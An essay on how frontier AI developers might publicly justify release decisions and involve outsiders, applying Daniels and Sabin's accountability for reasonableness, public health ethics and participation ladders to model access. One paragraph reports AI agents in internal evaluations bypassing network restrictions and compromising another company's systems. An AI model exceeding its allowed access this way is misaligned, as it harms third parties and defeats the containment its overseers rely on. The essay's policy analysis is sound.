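# Public justification and participation in frontier AI release decisions

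## What a release decision is and who is owed reasons for it

A release decision is a choice about who may use an AI model, in what form, when and with what safeguards. Deciding to withhold a model is also a release decision. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, make most of these decisions, though governments have begun to get involved. Most of the people who could benefit or be harmed have no part in the decision. They do not work for the developer, and many are not its customers.

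Public justification means defending a release decision with reasons that the people subject to it could accept as relevant, even if they disagree with the result. Participation means involving members of the public in a way that can affect the decision, from asking their opinion to letting them decide. A company can offer either without the other, and people disagree about whether the public can demand both, one or neither.

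### The release options

A developer with a newly trained model has roughly four options. It can keep the model for internal use. It can give selected organisations access before, or instead of, the general public, which is called trusted access. It can host the model on its own computers and let anyone use it through a website or a programming interface. Or it can publish the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that people can download and run their own copies. Intermediate options exist, and *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) describes a gradient from fully closed to fully open.

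How much the developer can undo depends on where a release falls on that gradient. With a hosted model, it can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, and block a user at any time. Once the weights are out, it can see little of what people do with their copies and has no practical way to recall them. Even hosted access is only partly reversible. Solaiman and colleagues note that people used early versions of ChatGPT and Bard, Google's chatbot, to generate malicious code. Closing an account does not delete code that its holder has already saved. The developer's control also has a drawback for users, because a hosted model may change overnight, while a downloaded copy stays as it was.

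Not everyone who can download a model's weights can run it. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large model whose weights Meta published, took at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors at early-2025 prices. Smaller models can run on a personal computer, but publishing the weights of a very large model may give well-funded organisations permanent access while leaving most individuals dependent on someone else to host it.

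Whether a decision can be reversed affects when a justification for it is useful. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that people control an irreversible decision only if someone can prevent or constrain it beforehand. Even a strong objection cannot undo a release of model weights if it is raised the day after.

After a developer cancels a launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, its staff can still use the model in research, coding and tests. Outsiders can be harmed even when a model is for internal use only, so that restriction is a poor guide to who bears the risk. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised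 traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July.

### Disclosure, justification, accountability and participation

People who call for more openness about releases often run together four things that a developer can do separately.

A developer can disclose information about a model without explaining why it released the model. For example, developers publish system cards with their models to report tests, risks and safeguards. A reader may learn from a system card that the model did badly on a test and still not learn why the developer thought the result tolerable.

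A developer justifies a release decision by giving its reason for it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites a 2025 European Commission framework that requires developers to explain, in a report on the model, why they are going ahead with deployment. The paper also lists an unsolved problem: how developers might apply their criteria for acceptable risk consistently enough for outsiders to compare them. Two companies could each give a coherent justification while relying on different ideas of how much risk is too much.

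Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, divide accountability into responsibility for the choice, answerability, and exposure to sanction. They say answerability requires that the decision-maker be able and willing to reveal its reasons, and that somebody else have a right to request them. A company that volunteers its reasons in a blog post meets only the first condition. They define sanctions broadly, so blame or lost business would qualify, but people who never bought the product have no business to withdraw. A developer would be accountable for a release if, for example, a supervisor could suspend public access to a hosted model when the developer failed to explain why it had overridden a warning. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, nothing of the kind exists for most laboratories, and an outsider can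 ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

It also matters whom the company answers to. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) distinguishes an organisation's accountability to those who gave it its powers from its accountability for what it has done to others. For example, earlier researchers found the World Bank remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. An AI company that reports faithfully to its board and investors could be in the same position.

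Participation gives outsiders some influence over the decision. A developer would offer it if, before publishing a model's weights, it asked a citizens' panel (a group chosen by lot to resemble the population) whether to publish them and promised to take the answer into account. Real examples tend not to cover release decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in September 2026 Microsoft opened a draft code of conduct for its models to six weeks of public comment. The draft covers how the models must behave, for instance that they must never resist shutdown, but not whether to release a particular model.

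### Where the idea of public justification comes from

Public justification began as an answer to a problem about states. A state makes all its citizens obey the same laws, even though they disagree, deeply and often reasonably, about religion and morality. John Rawls held that political power is proper only when those who use it sincerely believe that other citizens could reasonably accept their reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* places the idea between two more familiar tests, truth and actual consent. A policy must be more than correct, but it doesn't need everyone's actual agreement.

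The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* states the general principle that a coercive law is justified to a public if and only if each member has sufficient reason to endorse it. Philosophers disagree about whether everyone must share the same reasons, and about how far to idealise by considering what people would accept if they were better informed and reasoned well, rather than what they accept now. Some idealisation seems unavoidable, since otherwise one stubborn or confused person could veto anything. But it can tempt a company to conclude, without putting its reasons to anyone, that any reasonable person would accept them.

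Jürgen Habermas argues that justifying a norm requires a real discourse, in which the people concerned can contest the claim. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) draws on his contrast between solitary reasoning, addressed to nobody in particular, and justification addressed to those affected. A release memo that is never shared outside the company is solitary reasoning, however careful it is.

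Neither of these theories fits a company neatly, because a company launching a product is not passing a law. Most theorists of public justification focus on coercion, although some also consider other exercises of authority. T. M. Scanlon's contractualism applies more easily because it concerns what any person owes any other. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for general agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* stresses that objections must come from single individuals, so many small complaints cannot be added together to outweigh one person's grave one. Rawls's question applies directly when a government forbids a release, but Scanlon's is probably the better guide when a company makes the decision. Accountability for reasonableness, a standard Daniels and Sabin devised for limits on health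 care, turns a related idea into conditions that an institution can meet or fail.

### Levels of participation

Practitioners who run public consultations mostly use a scale from the International Association for Public Participation (IAP2), which three practitioners developed and IAP2 launched in 1998. In the 2019 version, each of the five levels comes with a promise to the public (IAP2, 2019). The release examples in the table are illustrations.

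| Level | Promise to the public | A possible version for a release |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | To keep people informed | The developer publishes a system card on launch day |
| Consult | To listen, and to report how comments influenced the decision | It invites comments on a draft release plan and replies to them |
| Involve | To reflect people's concerns directly in the alternatives | Hospitals and software maintainers help shape the safeguards under consideration |
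| Collaborate | To build advice into the decision as far as possible | A public panel helps to draw up the options and recommends one |
| Empower | To implement what the public decides | A panel's verdict settles whether the weights go out |

IAP2 regards every level as legitimate, depending on the goals, the time available and how much people care about the decision. Sherry Arnstein, a former adviser on citizen participation to a US federal housing programme, was much more critical. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) ranked eight rungs by how much power citizens had over the outcome, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. Arnstein put informing on the third rung and consultation on the fourth, and called both tokenism when officials offer nothing else. Informing people can be the most important first step towards participation, but people who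 have no way to reply or no power to negotiate have no assurance that anyone will heed them.

One of Arnstein's cases is a planning meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, about six playgrounds for small children. The neighbourhood was half black and half white, and the plan put four playgrounds in the white district and two in the black one. When black representatives pointed this out, a city official gave a long technical answer about land and costs per square foot. Most residents did not understand it, and they endorsed the plan. A long system card could have the same effect on readers who cannot judge the tests it reports.

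Arnstein thought that asking people could sometimes be worthwhile. In Denver, planners assumed that poor residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. Residents replied that the same shopkeepers gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, so planners and residents agreed to set up credit institutions instead.

Practitioners may be moving toward Arnstein's view of informing. IAP2 (2026) took comments until 17 June on a revision of its scale. Under the resulting proposal, informing would no longer count as a level of participation, according to JPW Communications' *2026 IAP2 Spectrum updates* (2026). Susanne Bankhead, a consultant who took part in the discussions, gives the reason there, which is that one-way communication does not influence a decision. IAP2 had not adopted the change when Bankhead wrote in August.

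Arnstein's ladder fits AI releases imperfectly. She wrote about neighbourhood programmes, where it was clear who the residents were, and still listed the difficulty of organising a representative and accountable citizens' group among the obstacles to participation. That difficulty is far greater for a model with users and bystanders all over the world.

### The ownership argument and the reply from imposed risk

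One view is that a developer owes outsiders nothing when it decides whether to release a model. The company paid for the model and owns it, so it may sell it or decline to, as any other firm may with its products. The best philosophical support for this view is the presumption in favour of liberty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Stanley Benn as saying that "the burden of justification falls on the interferer". Anyone who wants to stop or compel a launch would then have to justify doing so.

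Freese (2026), in *If the Risk Is Social, the Decision Cannot Remain Private*, grants that the risky decisions private companies take every day are usually unobjectionable, because the losses fall mainly on the companies and their owners. Freese objects that AI developers themselves describe consequences far beyond their own finances. A company can then keep much of the gain from moving fast while workers, governments and the public bear part of the loss.

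Freese seems to have the stronger argument about release decisions, and the presumption of liberty does not free the company from having to justify its decision. Benn places the burden of justification on whoever interferes, and a firm that exposes strangers to a new hazard is arguably interfering with them. Joel Feinberg's version would favor the firm more, because it covers only coercion. A sale is a matter between buyer and seller as long as it affects no one else.

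However, being owed reasons does not give someone a veto. If any risk to a stranger were enough to forbid an activity, nobody could drive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two deaths. Bob, who benefits greatly over his lifetime from living among cars, dies in an accident that was nobody's fault. Beforehand, he could not reasonably have rejected a rule that permits driving. Jeb, an Amish farmer who wants nothing from modern life, lives under a flight path that nobody consulted him about and dies when debris falls from an aeroplane. He bore a risk and got no benefit in return. People who use a model resemble Bob, while people who never use it but whose bank or hospital could suffer an attack made with it are closer to Jeb.

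The contractualist answer to Jeb is that he too benefits from a society in which people may pursue their own goals, even when some of those pursuits impose small risks on others. Developers could give the same answer, but it works only if the risks are small. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above ten per cent. That estimate concerns AI as a whole, and any single release may add very little to the risk. A developer can truthfully say so each time while the total risk grows. Whether the answer to Jeb holds for a given model therefore depends partly on evidence, most of which the company holds.

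The ownership argument is stronger for a decision to withhold a model than for a decision to release one. A would-be customer loses a product, and people do not ordinarily have a claim to be sold things. If the lost benefit is serious, such as help finding flaws in a hospital's software before attackers do, the hospital has a real complaint, but it must be compared with the complaint of anyone the release would harm. The hospital cannot reasonably reject the decision if every alternative puts a heavier burden on someone else, but it needs to know the reasons for the decision to judge whether that is true.

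Two other groups have complaints that ownership does not answer. The first is people whom internal use exposes to risk, as Hugging Face was, because a decision not to sell the model does not address that risk. The second is those left out of trusted access while a competitor gets in. Contractualists allow objections to how a rule distributes burdens, as well as to how large the burdens are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a lawn that survives as long as nine people in ten keep off it, and a rule that lets only a privileged racial minority walk there. The others can object even though the lawn would not survive everyone walking on it. A developer that chooses partners because they maintain software that millions depend on has a reason the excluded could accept as relevant, but choosing them because they are large customers is much harder to defend to the firms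 left out.

The argument from imposed risk shows that the people exposed to a risk are owed reasons, and perhaps honest notice of the danger. It does not obviously show that they are owed a say, since on Scanlon's view a company could in principle work out alone what nobody could reasonably reject. IAP2 goes further, holding as a core value that people affected by a decision have a right to be involved in making it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) similarly argues that private AI power should be subject to rules that a political community adopts in public, with published reasons and credible review of decisions. Someone who accepts Freese's argument but not these further premises could consistently hold that Anthropic or OpenAI must explain a release to the world and may then go ahead with it.

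## What public health ethics asks of those who decide

Even if a company may decide alone as long as it explains itself, someone has to define what counts as an adequate explanation. Health care has a widely used standard for this, which grew out of a dispute about private insurers in the United States. In the 1990s, managed care organisations, insurers that also control what treatment their members receive, refused to pay for some new drugs and procedures. Members had no vote on a refusal and often had no other plan to move to. Because people disagree about where fair limits lie, the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin asked in *Limits to Health Care* (1997) what would make an insurer's refusal legitimate to a member who thinks it wrong. Their answer, accountability for reasonableness, sets four conditions on how the insurer decides.

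### Why Daniels and Sabin turned to process

Insurers needed more than better principles. Daniels explains why in *Distributive Justice and the Use of Summary Measures of Population Health Status*, using a case about two patients and one donated heart. Alice and Betty will each die within a week without a transplant. With one, Alice would live two years and Betty twenty. Betty argues that the heart would do more good if she received it. Alice argues that two years is a great deal to give up, and that a lottery would at least leave her a chance. Daniels knows of no satisfactory way to decide between them.

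Adding up benefits causes similar trouble. In 1990 a commission in Oregon ranked treatments by cost and benefit, and it placed capping a tooth above removing an appendix. An appendectomy cost about $4,000, enough to cap many teeth, and by the commission's calculation those small benefits together outweighed the large one. Critics quickly attacked the ranking. But rejecting that result doesn't settle how many small benefits would outweigh a life, and people who think hard about such cases still disagree.

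Some countries appointed national commissions to write principles for setting priorities. Daniels (2000), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, cites a judgement that these principles proved too general and unclear in practice. Daniels also thinks a vote or a survey is not enough. A group that can buy only one flavour of ice cream can settle the choice by vote, because the losers give up only a preference. But people who lose a vote about medical treatment may lose something fundamental, and the majority may have acted for reasons the losers cannot regard as relevant.

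Daniels and Sabin therefore asked what would make a decision legitimate, which is different from being right. *From General Principles to Procedural Values*, a paper on digital health, illustrates the distinction with a criminal trial. We can accept a "not guilty" verdict as legitimate because the trial was fair, even if we think the jury got it wrong.

### The four conditions, applied to a heart drug

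One of Daniels's examples is clopidogrel, a blood-thinning drug. In the late 1990s it cost far more than aspirin and was about 8 per cent more effective at preventing infarctions, such as heart attacks, in people at high risk. An insurer might refuse to pay for it when a patient could take aspirin.

The publicity condition requires the insurer to make both the refusal and its rationale accessible to the public. The rationale will presumably be that the money can do more good elsewhere. Daniels observes that insurers were unlikely to specify whether the savings would treat other members or go to something non-medical. Once the insurer publishes its rationale, heart patients can press it to say where the money will go, and they can compare the rationale with earlier ones. Daniels likens a series of published rationales to case law, because people can use it to check whether the insurer is consistent,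 for instance whether it pays for a cancer drug with an equally small advantage at an equally high price.

Under the relevance condition, the insurer may rely only on reasons that managers, clinicians, patients and consumers can all agree are relevant to meeting members' varied needs with limited resources. They need not agree on the decision itself. A heart patient can accept that the cost to other members matters and still think that an 8 per cent improvement is worth paying for. But the patient could not be expected to accept that heart patients should be denied treatment because they are less likely than cancer patients to complain to the newspapers.

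For revision and appeals, the insurer needs a way for people to challenge its decision, and it must be able to change the decision when new evidence or arguments come in. The process has to handle both individual exceptions and changes to the rule itself. A patient who cannot tolerate aspirin needs an exception to a rule that may be sound in general, while a new trial showing a larger benefit would be a reason to change the rule for everybody.

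The last condition is regulation, which Daniels also calls enforcement. Somebody has to make sure that the insurer meets the other three conditions. Daniels allows this regulation to be voluntary or public, so it could come from a state agency or from an industry scheme that the insurer chose to join. This makes the framework much easier for a company to adopt, but it also means that a company can claim to satisfy the condition when nobody outside the industry has the power to correct the company.

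Daniels's larger aim was to make insurers' private decisions part of a public argument about how to use limited resources fairly. Citizens who had read many rationales, and seen some overturned, would be better able to tell their legislators what they wanted.

### What the framework says about participation

None of the four conditions requires the insurer to involve its members before it decides. Hutton Ferris and Kniess (2026), in *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?*, conclude that in this framework participation is neither necessary nor sufficient for legitimacy. They report Daniels's view that members of the public who join a committee do not represent wider groups, since no constituency elected them or can recall them. These members are useful because they may raise reasons the committee would otherwise miss, and because their presence makes the process easier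 to see.

Daniels cared about how lay people take part. Commenting in 2000 on a study of committees that decided about new technologies, Daniels noted that the single lay member of a cardiac committee had been less effective than the three on a cancer committee, and urged people who design such procedures to take the lesson seriously. Daniels later wrote of involving as broad a range of stakeholders as possible in vetting the reasons.

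Some researchers who apply the framework treat this advice as a requirement. *What do District Health Planners in Tanzania think about improving priority setting* states that the full range of relevant reasons can enter the discussion only if the full range of stakeholders participates. The paper also has a more demanding version of publicity, under which leaders must actively spread the message to every part of the public, so posting a long document on a website would not be enough.

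Hutton Ferris and Kniess doubt that participation is always worthwhile. When a hospital reviews its rules for limiting antibiotic use, they think experts will probably give better arguments about statistical risks and future resistance than people chosen at random. They also expect that once enough relevant reasons have come out, hearing more people adds little. But they find Daniels's account incomplete, because it values citizens' involvement where justice leaves the answer open, whereas many supporters of participation believe that citizens can make a decision more just.

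An AI developer could meet all four conditions without consulting the public before a decision, but it would have to let outsiders challenge the decision afterwards. A company that publishes its reasons but allows no challenge meets at most half of the conditions.

### Childress and colleagues on overriding individual claims

Daniels and Sabin wrote about refusals, but public health agencies also impose measures such as quarantine. *Public Health Ethics: Mapping the Terrain* (James Childress and colleagues, 2002) sets out five conditions for overriding an individual's liberty, privacy or similar claim for the sake of the public's health.

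Suppose an agency wants to detain a man with infectious tuberculosis who has stopped taking his medicine. Effectiveness means detention is likely to protect other people. Proportionality means this protection outweighs the man's loss of liberty. To show necessity, the agency must have looked for a less troubling policy that would work, such as offering patients incentives to finish their treatment. If it still has to detain him, least infringement requires it to keep the detention as short and mild as its purpose allows. Public justification means the agency explains the infringement of his liberty to the people concerned, including him.

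The two lists overlap mainly in requiring public reasons. The insurer in the clopidogrel case could meet Daniels and Sabin's conditions by publishing a relevant reason, hearing appeals and submitting to inspection, without showing that refusal was the least harmful way to save the money. Perhaps it could have bargained with the manufacturer over the price instead. Childress and colleagues would have the decision-maker consider such alternatives first. But their five conditions include no right of appeal and no enforcement, so a detained patient who thinks the agency misjudged the alternatives needs something like Daniels and Sabin's conditions to get a hearing.

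Covid policy showed how easily officials can skip these steps. Schüklenk, in *Public Health, Public Health Ethics Principlism, and Good Governance*, argues that governments had to show that the aim of a restriction outweighed its harms and that they had chosen the means that least infringed liberty, and that they showed neither. Ontario closed its provincial parks, making even a solitary bicycle ride on an empty trail illegal, although most infections happened in crowded rooms. Many countries shut schools largely to protect older people, and Schüklenk complains that politicians said they were following the science but never said publicly how great a loss to children that protection was worth.

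Schüklenk judges the closures severely, but the point about science holds whether or not one agrees. Epidemiologists can estimate how many infections a school closure prevents, but they have no special authority on how much schooling a child should give up to prevent one. Likewise, a developer that announces its tests show a model is safe enough is presenting a value judgement as a measurement.

Macuga (2025), in *Transparency as a double-edged sword*, argues that officials should explain their policies mainly because giving reasons treats people as moral agents, who can act on reasons. This holds whether or not people pay attention, and it makes a coercive policy more legitimate even if compliance and trust do not improve. Macuga accepts that reasons also help people who take them in to make an informed choice, but thinks this cannot be the whole justification, because an agency cannot ensure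 that everybody does so. Macuga applies the argument only to policies whose legitimacy is open to debate, so it does not support the idea that a company can make any release acceptable by explaining it well.

### The record in health care

*Priority Setting in Health Care* calls accountability for reasonableness probably the most widespread model for setting health priorities in the Western world. Daniels and Sabin (2008), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, list Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and Sweden among the systems explicitly applying it, along with parts of the American system such as the Veterans Administration. Daniels regarded private, for-profit managed care as the hardest case and observed that most of the uptake came elsewhere. This matters for AI because there is more evidence about how the model works in public bodies than in companies with investors.

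In England, the framework influenced the National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service on which treatments to fund. According to Daniels and Sabin, it helped shape NICE's thinking about social value judgements, which are choices that clinical evidence cannot settle, such as whether a patient's age should count. NICE also created a Citizens Council of thirty members of the public to advise it on such questions, but left decisions about particular drugs to its expert committees.

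The Council's advice did not bind NICE. In 2006 most members favoured a "rule of rescue", which would give extra priority to saving people in immediate danger of death. NICE declined to adopt one, explaining in its 2008 guidance on social value judgements that such a rule could deprive other patients of care, including anonymous future patients with nobody to argue for them. Arnstein would presumably have classed this as a form of tokenism, but NICE did more than a developer that collects comments and never replies. It asked a specific question and, when it rejected the answer, published a reason that critics could attack.

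Researchers used the conditions to judge an Ontario government programme for reducing waiting times. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities* reports that the programme's panels tried to rely on scientific evidence and other justifiable factors, but did not spell out their rationales or apply them consistently. Many stakeholders took part, but the public did not. The researchers concluded that the programme only partly met the relevance condition, because nobody could tell whether the public would have chosen the same reasons or applied them in the same way. A developer that consults only security specialists and large customers would face the same objection.

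The REACT project tried the framework where money was much tighter, in one district each of Tanzania, Kenya and Zambia. Researchers and district health managers together described how each district set its priorities, compared this with the four conditions, tried changes and reviewed the results. Jens Byskov and colleagues reported in 2014 that the values behind the framework matched those of health workers and community representatives in all three districts. But the districts interpreted and used the conditions differently. The effects ranged from greater awareness of fairness to wider involvement of staff and other stakeholders in setting priorities.

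REACT shows that officials with few resources can work with the conditions. It is weaker evidence that the conditions caused the changes, because the researchers helped bring about the changes they studied and worked in only one district per country. It also does not show whether residents became more willing to accept decisions that went against them, which the framework would need to achieve in the clopidogrel case.

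Daniels and Sabin expected transparent and consistent procedures to make decisions more acceptable to the people affected. *Does accountability for reasonableness work?* is a plan for studying whether they do in England's clinical commissioning groups, the local bodies that then bought health services, using an audit tool based on the framework's conditions. Researchers were still asking whether the framework worked years after health systems had adopted it, which suggests that it spread because people found the argument for it persuasive, not because anyone had measured its effects.

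### Objections to the framework

Daniels sometimes claims that a process meeting the conditions produces decisions that are fair as well as legitimate. Rid, in *Justice and procedure*, finds him remarkably unclear about how it would do so. John Rawls distinguished procedures like an honest lottery, where any result is fair because the procedure was followed, from procedures like a trial, where the correct verdict depends on whether the defendant committed the crime and even a well-run trial can convict an innocent person. If coverage decisions resemble lotteries, then two insurers that follow the same process and reach opposite decisions about clopidogrel have both decided fairly, which is hard to believe. If they resemble trials, an insurer can follow the process and still decide unfairly.

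Daniels can still appeal to legitimacy, which Rid's argument does not challenge. Legitimacy may be enough for an insurer, which can start paying for clopidogrel next year if its refusal turns out to be mistaken. It is less comforting when a company publishes the weights of a dangerous model, because the company cannot recall them. People harmed by the mistake might agree that the company followed a proper process and still have wanted, above all, the right decision. This is a good reason to use Childress's conditions alongside Daniels and Sabin's, since two of his, effectiveness and necessity, apply to the decision itself.

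Friedman (2008) objects to the relevance condition. Daniels would exclude reasons that rest on religious faith, on the ground that people who do not share the faith cannot be expected to accept them. Friedman would allow reasons of any kind and judge them by their consistency, plausibility and explanatory power, and also wants more public involvement at every stage. Suppose someone opposes a release because their religion forbids building thinking machines. A developer could set this objection aside under Daniels's condition but would have to answer it under Friedman's approach. Answering is a small burden if the developer is only taking advice, so Friedman's approach looks better for a consultation. If a panel could block the release, however, Daniels's restriction would protect everyone who does not share the religion.

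*If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism* makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the conditions exclude too little. Cost-effectiveness can count as a relevant reason, so the paper warns that a proper process could still sacrifice a few patients for many small gains. Where no principle settles the balance, decision-makers have to rely on intuition, which custom or vested interests can steer. Daniels and Sabin do say that every decision must meet general requirements of justice, such as non-discrimination. This rules out some of the worst results but would not obviously help a patient who is denied treatment so that a thousand teeth can be capped.

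Another worry is that the participants are not equals. Gibson, Martin and Singer (2005) studied priority setting in hospitals and proposed a fifth condition, empowerment, which requires an institution to reduce differences in power and give people an effective chance to take part. The lone lay member of the cardiac committee illustrates the need for it. Empowerment seems worth having as a separate condition, even though a committee that silences someone may miss relevant reasons and so arguably fail the relevance condition too. A person who reads the published rationale cannot tell what a junior nurse or a nervous patient decided not to say.

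### The conditions applied to a model release

A release can put people at risk, and a restriction can deny them access. The table treats both as burdens, so that Childress's conditions apply whichever way the developer decides. All the examples are hypothetical.

| Condition | Requirement on a release decision | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | The developer publishes the decision and its reasons where outsiders can find and follow them | It reports test results but not why it found them tolerable |
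| Relevance | The reasons are ones that users, bystanders and excluded firms could accept as bearing on the choice | It launches early to spoil a rival's announcement |
| Revision and appeals | Outsiders can challenge the decision, and someone with the power to change it replies | Objections go to an address that no decision-maker reads |
| Regulation | Someone checks that the developer meets the conditions above | Nobody notices when it skips a step in its own safety framework |
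| Empowerment | People with little money or expertise get help to take part | Large customers discuss the draft plan, while volunteer software maintainers never see it |
| Effectiveness | A release or restriction is likely to achieve its stated purpose | It withholds a model for safety when an equally capable one is free to download |
| Proportionality | The expected benefit outweighs the burden | It accepts a serious new risk to hospitals for a small gain in convenience |
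| Necessity | The developer has looked for a less harmful way to get the benefit | It publishes weights when hosted access would serve the same users |
| Least infringement | The burden is no larger than the purpose requires | It blocks a whole country to stop one group of attackers |
| Public justification | The developer explains the burden to those who bear it | It briefs partners and officials but not the people exposed |

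A developer can already meet some of these requirements on its own, such as publishing its reasons and considering alternatives. It cannot meet the requirement for regulation alone if voluntary schemes do not count. An appeal also has to reach somebody who can overrule the people who made the decision.

### How far the analogy with insurers holds

Philosophers have already applied accountability for reasonableness to AI, though to a different question. Pak-Hang Wong's *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) starts from the discovery that statistical definitions of fairness conflict. A tool that predicts reoffending can give risk scores that mean the same thing for two racial groups, or it can raise false alarms equally often in both, but it generally cannot do both if the groups reoffend at different rates. Wong argues that choosing between these definitions is a political question and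 proposes Daniels and Sabin's conditions as a way to settle it. Wong's case resembles insurance quite closely, and more closely than the release of a frontier model does, because a court knows which defendants it has scored and can tell them.

Release decisions raise the same kind of disagreement that led Daniels and Sabin to turn to process. A new model might save many millions of users a little time and also help a few criminals shut down a hospital. Deciding whether the first outweighs the second is the problem of the capped teeth again, made harder because nobody can know in advance how many hospitals would be shut down. Companies and their critics will probably still disagree after seeing the same evidence, so a demand for legitimacy makes sense here too.

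The relevance condition is harder to apply to AI releases. Daniels defends it by saying that everyone in an insurance plan shares the goal of meeting members' varied needs with limited resources. People exposed to an AI model have not joined any such group, and some would prefer that nobody built the model. Daniels also defines fair-minded people as those who seek terms of cooperation they can justify to each other. This definition could support the condition without requiring membership, but it would settle fewer disagreements. Ideas of fair-mindedness may also vary. *Inequitable access to healthcare in Africa* proposes reworking the framework around indigenous principles, and a company whose model reaches every continent cannot assume that everyone shares its staff's idea of a reasonable person.

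Developers might well justify a release by saying that a competitor will soon release an equally capable model anyway. A bystander could accept this reason as relevant if it means that withholding the model would not make anyone safer, but has no reason to accept it if it means that the developer would lose sales. Since it could mean either, the developer would have to say which it intends and, if it intends the first, show that the competitor's model is as capable and as close to release. An insurer that refuses clopidogrel because "the money is better spent elsewhere" has a similar burden.

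Another difference is that an insurer that refuses one treatment can in principle spend the money on another member, which is much of what makes the refusal defensible. Withholding a model usually frees nothing for anyone else, so it has to be justified by the harm it avoids. The contrast is less sharp in practice, because Daniels notes that American insurers at the time had no fixed budget for new treatments and could not say who gained from a refusal. Trusted access is probably the closest match to the insurer's choice, since a developer that can support only a limited number of early partners has to choose between, say, hospitals and banks.

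Estimates of what a model will do once millions of people use it are also much rougher than the evidence on clopidogrel. The insurer and the heart patient could argue about the same figure of 8 per cent, and a drug regulator had reviewed the drug's trials before any insurer had to decide. Two parties to a release decision might agree that the risk of a cyberattack is relevant but have no way to settle whether it is one in a thousand or one in ten. Publishing the details could also help an attacker, whereas an insurer's reasons for refusing a drug rarely endanger anybody. Biologists faced the same difficulty in the dispute over the 2011–12 bird flu papers.

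The largest problem is how to include outsiders whom a release may harm. *Stakeholder Participation for Legitimate Priority Setting* argues that people who bear a decision's negative consequences especially need good reasons to endorse the process. An insurer can identify these people from the claims it refused, but an AI developer does not know whose bank account or hospital will suffer, and the victims may never learn that a model was involved. An appeals procedure that relies on injured people to complain would miss most of them, so someone else would need to be able to object on their behalf, preferably before the release.

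The reason for publicity remains just as strong. Daniels thought people should know the grounds for decisions that fundamentally affect their well-being, and mentioned that members often had no real choice of another insurer. Even so, a member whose insurer refused to cover clopidogrel might have paid for it themselves or moved to an employer with a better plan, whereas bystanders to a model release have no similar way to avoid its effects.

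## Preparing the case for releasing or withholding a model

Before a developer can publish reasons that bystanders might accept, people inside the company have to work out those reasons. They have to explain why the company prefers this release to the alternatives, which test results, legal advice and a launch plan do not do. They also have to do this before the company decides, because a company that writes down its reasons afterwards will tend to find ones that support what it already did.

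### What a complete case contains

Imagine a developer with a new model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Its sales staff want to offer the model to everyone next month through a hosted service.

The case for launching the model next month should begin with the other options. The developer could give the model to hospitals and software maintainers first, launch it with the security features blocked, or wait until the developer's monitoring improves. If the developer considered only next month's launch, it cannot show that it looked for a less harmful choice, as Childress's necessity condition requires.

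The developer then has to report its tests and their limits. Suppose the model broke into 30 of 100 practice networks. A reader needs to know whether the safeguards were on, how long the testers tried, and whether the model might have detected that it was being tested. The successes are more informative than the failures, because they prove that the model can break into such networks, while someone with more patience or better instructions might be able to use it to break into the other 70.

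Expected benefits deserve the same detail as risks, and a company can easily exaggerate them. Finding software flaws helps only if someone fixes them, so a developer that cites the benefit to hospitals should estimate how many more flaws the maintainers of hospital software could repair in a month. It should also estimate how much of the benefit a delay would forfeit, since most of a benefit that arrives in March instead of January is not lost.

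In this example, the people at risk include patients of a clinic that runs old software and has never heard of the model. Tests of what a model can do don't show who would be harmed, so the developer has to identify these people separately. If the developer argues that rivals already offer a model as good, the case should name that model and include the comparison.

To reach a decision, the developer also has to state how much risk it would accept and whether the model falls above or below that limit. It should then say what would change its mind. For example, it might promise to widen access once maintainers have patched the worst flaws, or to suspend access if attackers start using the model faster than the developer can block them. In *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, Kembery and Reed (2024) ask for such conditions in the report on each access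 decision, along with the evaluations, the risks and benefits, and the likely implications. They suggest a long report and a short public version.

The case should probably record the expected revenue as well. Under the relevance condition, revenue is not a reason a bystander has to accept. But if the company leaves it out, a reviewer will find it harder to notice when revenue determined the decision.

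### The Access Assessment Matrix

Kembery and Reed considered companies' decisions about access ad hoc, opaque and short of evidence, so they proposed a framework that separates who gets a model from what they can do with it. The word "release" covers both. In their terms, an "access style" is a way of using a model, and an "access regime" is the full set of styles that a developer grants to different groups.

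Their Access Assessment Matrix is a grid with user groups down the side and access styles along the top. Each cell gets one of three ratings, depending on whether the evidence suggests that access would be safe and highly beneficial, is inconclusive, or suggests that access would be undesirable. The table uses their groups and styles, with invented ratings for the flaw-finding model.

| User group | Chat interface | Sampling API | Fine-tuning API | Downloadable weights |
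|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments and AI safety institutes | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unclear |
| Trusted auditors and partners | Safe | Safe | Unclear | Undesirable |
| Research community | Safe | Unclear | Unclear | Undesirable |
| The public | Unclear | Undesirable | Undesirable | Undesirable |

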